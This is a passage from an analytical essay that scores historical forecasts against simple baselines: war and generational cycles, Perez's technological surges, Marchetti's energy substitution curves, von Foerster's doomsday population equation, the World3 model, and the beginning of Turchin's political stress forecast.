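The war forecast is still unresolved. It has done poorly so far on Goldstein's chosen measure, American military spending, which rose from about 3% of GDP in 2001 to nearly 5% in 2010 but was back at about 3% in 2024. World military spending fits the forecast better, since it rose every year from 2015 to 2024. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also began the largest war in Europe since 1945, but no two great powers had fought each other directly by December 2026. The 1989 paper lists eight complete war cycles since 1530, which lasted from 28 to 65 years. A cycle that began when the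 Vietnam War ended in 1975 could therefore end at any time from 2003 to 2040.

Goldstein himself later emphasised the opposite trend. His *Winning the War on War* (2011) argued that armed conflict was declining worldwide.

Chase-Dunn and Podobnik (1995), in *The Next World War*, combined his cycle with the decline of American dominance, population pressure and inequality, and estimated that the chance of war among the leading states in the 2020s would be "as high as 50/50". They called this a guess, and added that even a one-in-four chance would justify urgent action. Cycle theorists rarely give a number, and this one can be compared with a simple baseline. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened for a while. After n years without an event, it gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of going another m years without one. In 1995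 the leading states had gone 49 years without a world war, so the chance of one in any given later decade was 1 − 50/60, or about 17%.

If the 2020s end without such a war, a 50% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.25 and a 17% forecast a score of 0.03. If war comes, the scores will be 0.25 and 0.69. Part of the reasoning behind the 50% forecast has already proved wrong. Chase-Dunn and Podobnik expected Japan and Germany to be the main challengers to the United States, and thought China would probably strengthen its ties with the United States. By 2026 China was the main rival, and Japan and Germany were still American allies.

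### Strauss and Howe's crisis

Strauss and Howe's *The Fourth Turning* (1997) also gave dates, forecasting that a sudden spark would set off a national crisis around 2005. If the crisis began on schedule, its climax was due around 2020 and its resolution around 2026. The book stated that before 2025 the United States would go through an upheaval comparable to the American Revolution, the Civil War, or the Depression and the Second World War together.

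Three earlier crises cannot support dates this exact. By their reckoning, the crises started in 1773, 1860 and 1929, with gaps of 87 and 69 years. Adding the shorter gap to 1929 gives 1998 and adding the longer gives 2016, so the record was consistent with the next crisis starting at any time between those years.

In *The Fourth Turning Is Here* (2023), Howe, writing after Strauss's death, dated the start of the crisis to the financial crisis of 2008, only three years after the forecast date of 2005. Many readers count this as a striking success, but its strength as evidence depends on how many other events would have qualified. The terrorist attacks of 2001, four years before the forecast date, and the pandemic of 2020 were national shocks of similar size. If three such shocks happen in 21 years, the chance that at least one comes within three years of any chosen date is 1 − (6/7)^7, or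 66%. Even if the theory had made the crisis certain, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.5.

Howe now expects the climax around 2030 and the resolution in the early 2030s, so by his own account the climax did not come around 2020 and the resolution due in 2026 has not arrived. To his credit, he did not claim the pandemic and the disputed presidential election of 2020 as the climax, though he could have.

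### Perez's golden age

The economist Carlota Perez's theory of technological change has more detail about causes and less about dates. She counts five technological revolutions, starting in 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971, the last with Intel's microprocessor. Each drives a "great surge of development" that lasts half a century or more. She adopted that term to break with Kondratiev's theory of long waves, which forecasts upswings and downswings in total growth. A surge is the spread of a technology through an economy, and it need not show up in GDP.

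Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, sets out the sequence:

1. The old technologies run out of profitable uses, and investors move their money to new ones. This begins the **installation** period, two or three turbulent decades in which many firms fail and inequality rises.
2. Investors start buying shares for quick gains instead of dividends, and a bubble forms. At the peak of the internet boom, shares on the NASDAQ exchange sold for more than 200 times earnings on average. The bubble also pays for infrastructure such as canals, railways or telecommunications networks, which would otherwise have been too slow to pay off.
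3. The bubble bursts. Recession and public anger lead governments to restrain finance. Perez calls this the **turning point**.
4. With finance under control, firms invest for the long term and the technology spreads through the whole economy. This **deployment** period is the golden age, such as the Victorian boom or the decades after the Second World War.

Perez published the theory in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), soon after the internet bubble burst. According to Stratechery, a technology business newsletter, the book was surprising at the time because it placed the internet in the middle of its development when many investors thought it was finished. She was right about that, but anyone who expected the number of internet users to keep rising would have reached the same conclusion. Perez wrote that a golden age could follow, "depending on the institutional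 and social choices made".

It did not follow, and a larger crash came in 2007–08. By 2009 Perez treated the two crashes as a single event, the equivalent of 1929 in two stages. In her account, the first had not been enough because its losses were mostly confined to the NASDAQ and interest-rate cuts ended the recession quickly. Scandals such as Enron involved industrial companies more than banks, so new laws targeted company management instead of finance. China and the former Soviet bloc had also opened to trade, which created new demand and supplied cheap credit. Without a painful recession, she argued, governments felt no pressure to regulate, and speculation resumed.

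But the second bubble meets only half of her own definition of a major technology bubble, in which investors concentrate on the new technologies and share prices decouple from the real economy. In the 2000s technology shares stayed roughly flat, and cheap credit flowed into housing and finance. She acknowledges this and calls the episode an "easy liquidity bubble". Even so, the turning point had come to include a kind of crash that her original sequence did not require.

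The golden age still did not arrive. Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, dated the turning point "2007–???" and wrote that its length depends on how well governments respond. strategy+business' *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age?*, a roundtable held about a decade after the crisis, records her reasons why this turning point was already the longest. She said that daily life was changing more deeply and globally than before, and that people lived longer, so an older generation took longer to hand over power. She also said that global companies' interests had diverged from those of their home countries, that governments had chosen austerity, and that too few leaders had seen the 2008 crisis as a real threat. In 2019 she compared the present to the 1930s.

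Perez became more hopeful during the pandemic. Her *Articles and Blogs* lists a 2020 piece on the crisis as a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity" and a 2021 piece titled "The Golden Age at our Doorsteps". But "A long delayed golden age" (June 2022) gives six reasons for the delay, three from the nature of the revolution and three from its context. She considered the most important to be China and a global financial system cut off from the real economy. In 2024 she still described the revolution as much longer than earlier ones.

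By her own dates, the golden age began 20 to 35 years after the revolution started in each of the first four surges, if one uses the American date of 1943 for the fourth. The fifth surge was 55 years old in 2026, and its golden age had still not begun. She never named a year for it, so this can't be scored as a missed date, but the regular timing in her theory has broken down in the only surge she forecast while it was happening.

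It is unclear whether she is right about the delay. Stratechery argues, with some doubt, that the golden age has already happened. On this reading, deployment began after 2000, as more than four billion people went online, established companies such as Apple and Google produced the best returns, and venture capital became routine. Two careful readers can therefore apply the same theory to the same twenty years and disagree about whether the golden age is over or has yet to begin.

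The share of income going to the richest 10% of Americans could settle whether a golden age has begun. Perez showed that this share was nearly half before the crashes of 1929 and 2007 but only about a third in the 1950s and 1960s, and she expects a golden age to reverse the rise. It was still about half in the late 2010s, which supports her dating. Her theory would be much easier to test if she had defined a golden age by a fall in this share.

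### The scores

The verdicts below use the forecasters' original dates where they gave any.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kondratiev: a downswing after 1914–20 | 1920s | Depression from 1929 | Weak hit, no year or depth given |
| Mensch: innovations cluster around 1989 | 1975 | Depends on the list used | Cannot be scored |
| Forrester: depression in the 1980s | Around 1980 | Severe recession, then a long expansion | Miss |
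| Batra: depression in 1990–96 | 1987 | Eight-month recession | Miss |
| Goldstein: military spending falls | 1988–89 | Fell to about 3% of GDP | Hit, but so was the trend |
| Goldstein: low inflation in the 1990s | 1988–89 | Inflation stayed low | Hit, but so was "no change" |
| Goldstein: faster growth from about 1995 | 1988–89 | Steadier, barely faster | Mostly a miss |
| Goldstein: inflation rises from about 2005 | 2004 | Fell until 2020, brief surge in 2021–23 | Miss |
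| Goldstein: strong growth, peaking about 2015 | 2004 | Weak before 2015, faster after | Miss |
| Goldstein: war peak in the late 2020s, price peak about 2030 | 2004 | No direct great-power war yet | Open |
| Chase-Dunn and Podobnik: up to 50% chance of war among leading states in the 2020s | 1995 | None yet | Open until 2030 |
| Strauss and Howe: crisis starts about 2005 | 1997 | Financial crisis in 2008 | Near hit, but a likely one |
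| Strauss and Howe: climax about 2020, resolution about 2026 | 1997 | Howe now expects both around 2030 or later | Miss |
| Perez: a golden age can follow the dot-com crash | 2002 | None by her own account | Overdue, but no date given |

None of the forecasts that have come due clearly did better than a simple alternative. The table also contains less evidence than its number of rows suggests, because the rows are not independent: the forecasts by Goldstein and by Chase-Dunn and Podobnik all rest on the same dating scheme.

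### Learning or escape

Forecasters can legitimately change a date if they record the old forecast as a miss, but long-wave forecasters rarely record their misses. Batra later predicted an inflationary depression in *The Crash of the Millennium* (1999), but inflation stayed low.

A revision is more convincing if the forecaster gives a reason that the original theory already contained. Perez's first revision had such a reason. Her theory required a crash to produce a painful recession and then regulation, and the crash of 2000 produced little of either. One could have noticed this in 2003, before the second bubble burst. Her later revisions are weaker. The crisis of 2008 did bring a deep recession, public anger and new financial regulation in the United States and Europe, but no golden age followed. She explained this only afterwards, by longer lives, global companies and leaders who did not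 feel threatened. Some of these explanations may be true, but she could have offered others just as easily if the golden age had come early.

Howe's revision fails in a different way. If the crisis simply started three years late, the climax should move from 2020 to 2023 and the resolution from 2026 to 2029. Howe instead moved the climax by about ten years, which lengthened the time from start to climax from 15 years to about 22. Turchin accused Strauss and Howe of stretching historical phases in the same way.

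Goldstein changed a measure as well as a date, replacing battle deaths in great-power wars with military spending. He had a sound reason, since great powers have prepared for war with each other but not fought one since nuclear weapons arrived, and he had used battle deaths for earlier centuries mainly because spending data did not exist. The change also made his forecast easier to refute, because battle deaths between great powers would have been zero in both the 1980s and the 1990s. After 2010 the spending data went against his forecast, which would be less likely if he had chosen the measure to protect his theory.

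Even an honest revision makes a later success weaker evidence for a theory. In the earlier example, where crises start in 5% of years, a hit for a theorist who was certain of a crisis within ten years had a likelihood ratio of 2.5. If the theorist gets a second ten-year window after the first miss and a third after the second, the chance that a crisis falls in one of the three is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%, and the ratio drops to about 1.3. If a climax comes around 2030, it will count as a hit for Howe's 2023 forecast, but anyone judging the generational theory as a whole should also count the miss of 2020.

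## Forecasts from growth curves and the World3 model

A growth curve gives a number for every year, so anyone can measure its error and check whether a simpler method would have come closer. A theory of fixed cycles is harder to score, because it may produce only one forecast in a generation, and people then argue over whether the event counted. Marchetti's curves for the world's energy mix and von Foerster's curve for world population can both be scored year by year. The World3 simulation can be too, though with more difficulty.

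### Marchetti's energy curves

Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist, worked in the 1970s at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. He treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for a single market, much as species compete for a habitat. He took the mathematics from John Fisher and Robert Pry, who had found in 1970 that when a new product displaces an old one, its market share f follows

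ln(f/(1 − f)) = at + b

where t is the year and a and b are constants fitted to past data. The share itself traces an S-shaped curve, but the left-hand side plotted against time is a straight line, so a forecaster only has to extend the line.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1978), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, found that a new energy source takes about 100 years to go from 1% of the world market to 50%. The log-odds of its market share rise from −4.6 to 0 over that period, so the slope a is about 0.046 a year.

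With more than two competitors, the lines can't all stay straight, because the shares have to add up to 100%. Marchetti and his colleague had new sources rise and old ones fall along straight lines, and gave the remainder to the oldest source that was still growing. When that source began to decline, the next one took over the remainder. In their projection for the end of the century, most of the remainder went to natural gas. When they assumed a faster build-up of nuclear power, its extra share came mainly from gas, and oil's share hardly changed.

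They fitted about 300 examples from 60 sets of data and reported consistently good fits. Their boldest claim was that wars, depressions and embargoes had caused only small deviations from the curves, and that the shares had then returned to their lines. American coal fell far below its line during the Depression and was back on it by 1940. They concluded that "all perturbations are reabsorbed elastically without influencing the trend", and suspected that the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". They thought even the oil price rises after 1973 were unlikely to change the rates of substitution.

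They also ran a retrodiction, fitting the curves only to data from 1900 to 1920 and extending them for 50 years. The error at the end was about 7%, despite a depression and a world war. This is better evidence than a good fit, but they had worked out the model's rules from the same history and knew how it had turned out. They were also sometimes lenient with data that didn't fit. The French curves had a twist at the Second World War, and they noted that everything would fit again if one removed the five years of occupation.

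When Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) published the work as a research report under the same title, the preface suggested that the curves had "great predictive power". By 2000, the forecasts could be checked against outcomes. The forecasts and outcomes below are from Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), *Energy scenarios*. The last column gives the approximate shares in 1974, when Marchetti's data ended, as a "no change" forecast.

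| Source | Marchetti's forecast for 2000 | Actual share in 2000 | Share in 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 47% |
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | 19% |
| Coal | 10% | 25% | 27% |
| Mean error | 18 points | | 6 points |

Marchetti correctly forecast the direction of change for oil and gas. He deserves some credit for this, because oil's share had been rising for decades and many people in 1974 would have expected it to keep rising. But the changes were far smaller than he forecast, and his mean error was three times that of a forecast of no change in the mix.

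His forecasts for single countries were worse. The 1978 report forecast that oil would practically disappear as a primary energy source in West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium by 2000, but it still supplied about a third of primary energy or more in all four. The most accurate number in the world forecast was probably the 6% share for nuclear power in 2000, which was about right. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had called nuclear energy the weakest point of their predictions. Its share was still too small to estimate a slope, so they chose a cautious figure after looking at the power stations planned or under construction.

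### Repairs to the energy model

Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian energy scholar, concluded that Marchetti was wrong to think that nothing could influence the system. As Devezas and colleagues quote him, many forces began reshaping it after 1973, and steady substitution gave way to largely stable shares. He pointed to the worldwide revival of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and China's surprising gains in efficiency. If he is right, the claim that made the curves interesting was wrong, because these shocks did change the trend.

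Devezas and colleagues accepted that the deviation was "astonishing" but thought Marchetti had misidentified the competitors. They merged oil and gas into one source, since the same companies often extract both with similar methods and move them through pipes. This makes the pattern before 1974 look more regular, with each source dominant for about two long waves. But the forecast is still wrong, because Marchetti's figures imply that oil and gas together would supply 77% of the world's energy in 2000, and they supplied 62%.

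They also counted efficiency as an energy source, treating the fuel it saved as energy supplied. By 2000 the world produced about 45% more output per unit of energy than in 1970. In their example, if output per unit of energy rises by half, a fuel with 45% of the market counts as only 30%, and the other 15 points count as efficiency. With this adjustment, the shares again roughly followed S-curves.

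A steady gain in efficiency makes any constant share look like a falling one, so the method would find orderly substitution even in an energy mix that never changed. Dividing the actual shares for 2000 by 1.45 lowers oil from 37% to about 26%, close to Marchetti's 25%, but it lowers gas to 17%, even further from his 52%. Their own projection to 2020 is also partly circular, because they fitted the curves to both past data and the US Energy Information Administration's forecast of nearly constant fuel shares and 2% yearly efficiency gains.

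Modis, who searched for the 56-year wave discussed earlier, tried a different correction. In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, Modis (2024) calls Marchetti's description "unquestionably no longer valid" and finds that coal and gas had begun to depart from their trend lines in the mid-1960s, a decade before Marchetti published. Supporters generally dismissed such deviations as temporary, and IIASA was still publishing the unchanged model in 2002. The claim that the system absorbs all shocks made the deviations easy to dismiss, because it implied that any departure from the curve would soon correct itself.

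Modis paired coal with oil as the dirtier energy sources, and gas with hydroelectric power as the cleaner ones. Devezas had paired oil with gas. Both had plausible reasons, and both kept a grouping that gave straight lines. Five energy sources can be grouped in 52 ways, so it isn't surprising that some of those groupings give straight lines.

His data end in May 2018, so the years since then are a fair test of his forecasts. He expected wind, solar and other new renewables to have 1.6% of the market in 2025 and to overtake nuclear power only in the late 2030s. BP, whose statistics he used, reported that they had overtaken it in 2019, and by 2023 they had about 8%. He also forecast that American oil production would fall to 2,900 million barrels in 2025, as fracking passed the midpoint of its S-curve in 2021. Production in 2025 was about 4,900 million barrels. A forecast of no change from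 the 2018 level of about 4,000 million would have missed by less than half as much. His forecast of total world energy use was good, within about 4% in 2023.

The original model also underestimated the recent growth of solar power. The 1979 report predicted that solar energy would be negligible for 50 years, on the grounds that new sources take a century to reach half the market. The forecast held for four decades, and solar supplied only about 1% of the world's energy in 2019. Its share then more than doubled in four years, much faster than a century-long curve implies.

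### The doomsday equation

Most models of animal populations assume that growth slows as numbers rise, because individuals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed the opposite for humans. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at defeating disease and hunger, and the growth rate per person should rise with the number of people. If it rises in proportion, the yearly increase depends on the square of the population, and the solution has the form

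N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where N is the population and t₀ is the date at which it becomes infinite. They fitted this to their 24 estimates by least squares and got K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87, with a typical error of 7%. Because k is almost exactly 1, the population doubles whenever the time remaining halves. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, works out that it would have been doubling every five years by 2016.

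The table compares the formula's predictions with the actual population, in billions. The third column is a simple alternative forecast that starts from the actual 1960 population and assumes growth of 1.9% a year, the average rate of the 1950s.

| Year | Doomsday formula | Constant 1.9% growth | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
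| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 9.3 | 7.9 |

Several writers have praised the formula's accuracy up to the early 1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) describes the predictions as remarkably accurate until around 1993. They were fairly accurate, but assuming constant growth gave a closer figure for every year in the table. The United Nations' 1958 projection for 2000, about 6.3 billion, was closer still.

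Some of the formula's accuracy was also luck. It implies a growth rate of 0.99/(t₀ − t), which is 1.5% for 1960, 2.1% for 1980 and 3.7% for 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, well above the formula's rate, and then declined. It fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, but the extra people born in the 1960s kept the total population above the formula's prediction for about 20 more years. Someone who checked only total population would have thought the theory still held long after its mechanism had stopped.

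Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Women had about five children on average in 1960. According to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, a summary of UN figures, they had 3.3 in 1990 and have 2.3 now. Schooling, contraception, city life and better child survival all contributed. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The coalition argument was partly right about death rates, since cooperation did defeat many diseases, but it assumed that birth rates would stay high.

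The curve was also bound to fail well before 2026. By about 2009 it required the population to grow 5.5% a year. That is about the highest national birth rate on record, so the whole world would have had to match it with nobody dying. Demographers made a cruder version of this argument in the 1960s, that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The public health expert Harold Dorn, quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". He was right that the forecast would fail, but it took more than 30 years.

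World population was about 8.3 billion in July 2026, according to the UN figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). Even with the same K and t₀ moved to 2032, the latest date within its margin of error, the formula overestimates the 2026 population at about 31 billion.

### Whether they meant it

Von Foerster chose the exact day as a joke. November 13 was his birthday, and *The New York Times* reported in 1960 that he had looked for a suitable date near the middle of the fitted interval and found a Friday the thirteenth.

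It is less clear how seriously the rest of the paper was meant. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, finds a magician's showmanship in the paper. Its best-known line is that our great-great-grandchildren will be "squeezed to death", and von Foerster's archive shows that in an earlier version they were to "choke". Yet he defended the work vigorously in *Science*. He wrote a withering reply to one letter, then had to revise it at the last minute because the letter turned out to be a joke. When a woman in Nova Scotia wrote to him about forced pregnancies, he promised to use what influence he had for women's right to decide. This suggests that he wanted birth rates to fall, as Rocha says, and did not expect the population to become infinite.

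MacEachern thinks the archive cannot settle the question, but scoring the forecast doesn't require an answer. A prediction that population will follow a curve if it keeps following the curve can't fail. The forecast can still be scored on how well the curve matched population growth in the decades after 1960, and assuming constant growth would have been more accurate.

The paper's other forecast, that technology would feed at least three more generations, has held up so far, although many writers at the time expected famine. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Food supply per person is now about a third higher than in the early 1960s, even though the population has grown by more than 170%. The period is not quite over, but unlike the paper's famous date, this forecast has been more accurate than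 a popular rival.

### Refitting the hyperbola

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted the inverse of population (1/N) against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the date of infinite population. From 1700 to 2000, the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, near von Foerster's date.

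Before 1700 the population grew much more slowly, and the curve for that period extrapolates to infinity in the year 3130. Von Foerster and colleagues had written that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Elizabeth I to within 110, but on modern estimates both would have been wrong by about a thousand years. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, so the hyperbola describes three unusual centuries, and von Foerster's curve for two millennia obscured the change.

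Even within those centuries, the data only loosely determine the date. According to Yakovenko, an earlier study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette used data up to 2000 and assumed infinite population in 2030, 2040 or 2050. Slightly changing the exponent gave a reasonable fit for each date.

After 2000 the points leave the line. Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak:

N = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

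Here C is 2.63 × 10¹¹, t₀ is 2030 and τ is 32 years. Far from t₀, τ hardly matters and the curve nearly matches the old hyperbola. Near t₀ it levels off, peaks at C/τ, or 8.23 billion, and then falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

The peak of 8.23 billion that Yakovenko forecast is no longer possible. The UN's estimate for July 2026 is already higher, four years before his peak was due. He warns that his fit applies to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. But those stood at 8.06 billion in 2023, and at the current growth of 0.83% a year they would have passed 8.23 billion in 2026 too. His formula also requires growth to have slowed to about 0.4% by 2026. The UN expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 10.6 billion in 2092. Those projections may be too high, since birth rates in several countries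 have fallen faster than demographers expected.

Andrey Korotayev, the co-author of Turchin's review of his 2010 forecast, applied the same mathematics to the whole history of the Earth. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, started with a list of milestones, running from the origin of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA, that Modis had compiled and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had used in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Korotayev took one divided by the years until the next milestone as the rate of change, y, and found

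y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

with an R² of 0.999, meaning that the curve accounts for nearly all the variation. A similar list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027.

A gap of (2029 − t)/2.054 means that each milestone comes about halfway between the previous one and 2029. Lists of memorable events tend to follow this pattern, because people record recent changes in decades and ancient ones in hundreds of millions of years. The high R² adds little support for the equation. If each milestone came at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way from the previous one to the end date, a straight line fitted on logarithmic scales running from ten billion years to ten would still have an R² of about 0.996.

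The date is also less precise than the fit suggests. Moving 2029 by 20 years makes no visible difference to how well the curve fits an event a million years ago, so the date depends mostly on the last few milestones, and someone had to choose which recent inventions to include. The agreement among the three sources, which give 2027, 2029 and 2030, is therefore weaker than it looks. Panov and Modis chose landmarks from the same history, and the population curve describes only its last few centuries.

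Korotayev argues that the date marks an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow down. Kurzweil read the same milestones as a sign of unprecedented acceleration, so the curve supports opposite forecasts for the 2030s. Neither man defined what would count as a milestone after 2029. The argument that artificial intelligence could restart hyperbolic growth needs its own evidence, and a later section discusses it.

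### How World3 works

World3 is a simulation model, not a fitted curve. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens built it at MIT for the Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople and scientists, using Forrester's system dynamics. The model tracks stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down over time, mainly population, industrial capital, farmland, persistent pollution and non-renewable resources. Equations set the flows in and out of each stock, such as births and deaths, or investment and the wearing out of machines.

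Reinforcing loops drive growth in the model. A larger population has more children, and more factories produce more goods that can be used to build factories. Other loops slow growth, because crowding, hunger and pollution shorten lives and old machines need replacing. The system overshoots because some of these effects are delayed. Pollution, for example, takes decades to affect health and harvests.

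The model's resource equation shows how a collapse begins. Industry uses 5% of its capital to obtain resources until about 60% of the original stock is left. That share rises to 10% when half the stock is left, 20% at 40% and 50% at 30%. Eventually the remaining capital can't replace machines as fast as they wear out. Industrial output then falls, farms lose fertiliser and equipment, health services shrink, and the death rate rises.

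Later comparisons with data have mostly used four scenarios:

- **Business as usual**, the standard run of 1972, continues past policies and collapses because resources run short.
- **Business as usual 2** doubles the initial resources and collapses because of pollution.
- **Comprehensive technology** adds rapid progress in recycling, farming and pollution control, and avoids a full collapse.
- **Stabilised world** adds small families and a limit on industrial growth, and has no collapse.

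*The Limits to Growth* did not predict that gold would run out by 1981, though critics often cite this as a failed forecast. As an arithmetical illustration, one of its tables shows that known reserves of gold would last nine years and those of petroleum 20 if consumption kept growing exponentially. The same table gives 29 years for gold and 50 for petroleum if reserves were five times as large, and the model itself assumed a much larger stock.

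A University of Sussex group that included the long-wave economist Christopher Freeman raised a more serious objection. In *Models of Doom* (1973), they showed that steady progress in finding resources, recycling and controlling pollution could postpone or prevent the collapse. The dispute was about how quickly technology would improve over the next century, and no data from before 1972 could settle it.

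### World3 against the data

Graham Turner, a physicist at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared the 1972 runs with data for 1970–2000 in a 2008 paper. He found that population, industrial output, food, services and pollution had followed the business-as-usual run quite closely, and matched the comprehensive technology and stabilised world runs badly. He later extended the data to 2010 and reached the same conclusion. Newspapers reported his findings as evidence that *The Limits to Growth* had been right about collapse.

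The data do match the business-as-usual run, but the runs that failed had little chance of matching. The stabilised world run of 1972 assumed that from 1975 couples would have two children on average and industrial capital would stop growing. Nobody adopted these policies, so the mismatch shows only that the run's assumptions weren't met. In the business-as-usual run, growth continues smoothly until the early twenty-first century, and the resource equation has little effect until about half the stock has gone. Extending the trends of 1970 would also have predicted more people, more industry and more carbon dioxide in 2000. Turner's comparison could have refuted World3 if growth had stopped early or the model's numbers had been far off, so it gives the model some support, but it couldn't distinguish a world heading for collapse from one that would keep growing.

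Another weakness of Turner's resource measure is that nobody can observe the total stock of non-renewable resources, so he used high and low estimates of fossil fuels. This stock is the least certain variable, yet it matters most because the timing of the collapse in the business-as-usual scenario depends on it.

Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared all four scenarios with data up to about 2020. The best matches were business as usual 2, which ends in collapse, and comprehensive technology, which declines only moderately. Business as usual was no longer among the closest. Stabilised world was the worst match, but Herrington noted that the absolute differences were often not yet large and that the four scenarios diverge much more after 2020.

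If two World3 scenarios predict nearly the same values for a given year, data from that year have a likelihood ratio close to 1 between them, however accurate the match. The scenarios in the 2004 version of the model introduce new policies only in 2002, so earlier data can't separate runs that differ only in policy. Herrington's result is evidence against the smaller resource stock of the standard run, but it gives little evidence about whether a collapse will follow.

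In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues instead adjusted the model's parameters by computer until its output fitted recent data as closely as possible. The recalibrated model still overshoots and declines, with somewhat higher and later peaks than the standard run and a downturn beginning within about a decade. Because Nebel and colleagues used the data to set the parameters, the improved fit does not test the model. They warned that its equations hold only while the variables are rising, because social and economic relationships would probably change in a collapse. The caution is sensible, but it removes much of the basis for forecasting anything after the peak.

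The standard run can now be checked at a point where it differs from a simple extension of the trend. In Turner's account, industrial output per person starts to fall around 2015 and population around 2030. UN statistics show that manufacturing output per person rose by about a sixth between 2015 and 2023, despite the pandemic. Population is still growing by 0.83% a year, which makes a peak by 2030 very unlikely. Extending the trend gave a more accurate forecast of industrial output, so the 1972 forecast of when it would peak should count as a miss.

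The peaks in Business as usual 2 and the recalibrated model come later, and these forecasts are still unresolved. Their supporters can fairly say that the first run always had the most pessimistic resource assumption. But doubling the assumed resource stock, which nobody can measure, also postponed the forecast peak, much as long-wave forecasters postponed their dates. In Earth4All (2022), a newer simulation that Randers helped build, current policies continue to 2100 without a global collapse, although wellbeing falls and the risk of regional breakdowns rises. The remaining World3 forecasts will be much easier to judge by the mid-2030s, when industrial output should have been falling for several years if the recalibrated model is right.

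## The 2010 forecast of unrest in the United States and Europe

Peter Turchin's forecast has a better claim to success than any forecast in the last two sections. Extending the trend would have been more accurate than Marchetti's energy shares and most of the long-wave dates, but in 2010 it would have wrongly predicted a quiet decade. It is less clear that Turchin's forecast succeeded because of the theory behind it.

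### The Political Stress Indicator

According to structural-demographic theory, when workers are plentiful, wages lag behind economic growth, and employers and investors keep more of what the economy produces. The number of people who are rich or trained for positions of power then outgrows the number of positions, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. Some of those who miss out form a "counter-elite" that recruits discontented workers against the people in office. Meanwhile, the state runs into debt and loses public trust.

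The Political Stress Indicator (PSI) multiplies three factors:

PSI = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

| Factor | Formula | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential | (1/w) × (share in cities) × (share aged 20–29) | w is the typical wage divided by GDP per person |
| Elite mobilisation potential | (1/ε) × E/(sN) | ε is average elite income divided by GDP per person, E the number of elites, N the population and s the number of government jobs per person |
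| State fiscal distress | (Y/G) × (1 − T) | Y/G is national debt divided by GDP, and T the share of people who trust the government |

If the three factors rise by 20%, 100% and 50%, the average rise is 57%, but the PSI rises to 1.2 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.6 times its original value. Multiplying the factors reflects the idea that each pressure has little effect without the others, since angry workers without leaders achieve little, as do ambitious leaders without followers. Multiplying also compounds errors, so if each factor is 20% too high, the PSI is 73% too high.

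The elite factor contains a second amplifier. Turchin does not count American elites year by year. He calculates their share of the population, e = E/N, from wages. The share grows when the relative wage is below a set level w₀, at a rate of μ₀(w₀ − w)/w, where μ₀ is a constant fitted to data. Elites then divide among themselves whatever the workers don't receive, so ε = (1 − λw)/e, where λ is the share of the population in the labour force. Putting this into the formula gives

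elite mobilisation potential = e²/(s(1 − λw))

The factor therefore rises with the square of the elite share, so the doubling in the example requires only 41% more elites per person. The relative wage also drives two of the three factors, so popular hardship and elite competition can be expected to rise together in the model.

The PSI has no natural unit, and Turchin and Korotayev don't specify a level at which an outbreak of unrest becomes likely, so a forecaster can use only whether the index is rising or falling and how fast.

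### What the forecast rested on

Turchin published the forecast in February 2010 as a short letter to the journal *Nature*. He cited stagnant wages, growing inequality, too many graduates with advanced degrees and rising public debt. He based the date mainly on a 50-year cycle of American violence, which pointed to a peak around 2020, but also mentioned a coming dip in the Kondratiev wave and a growing number of people in their twenties. That year, the Lexington Institute's commentary *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?* presented a "predictable, 50-year cycle" as his main claim.

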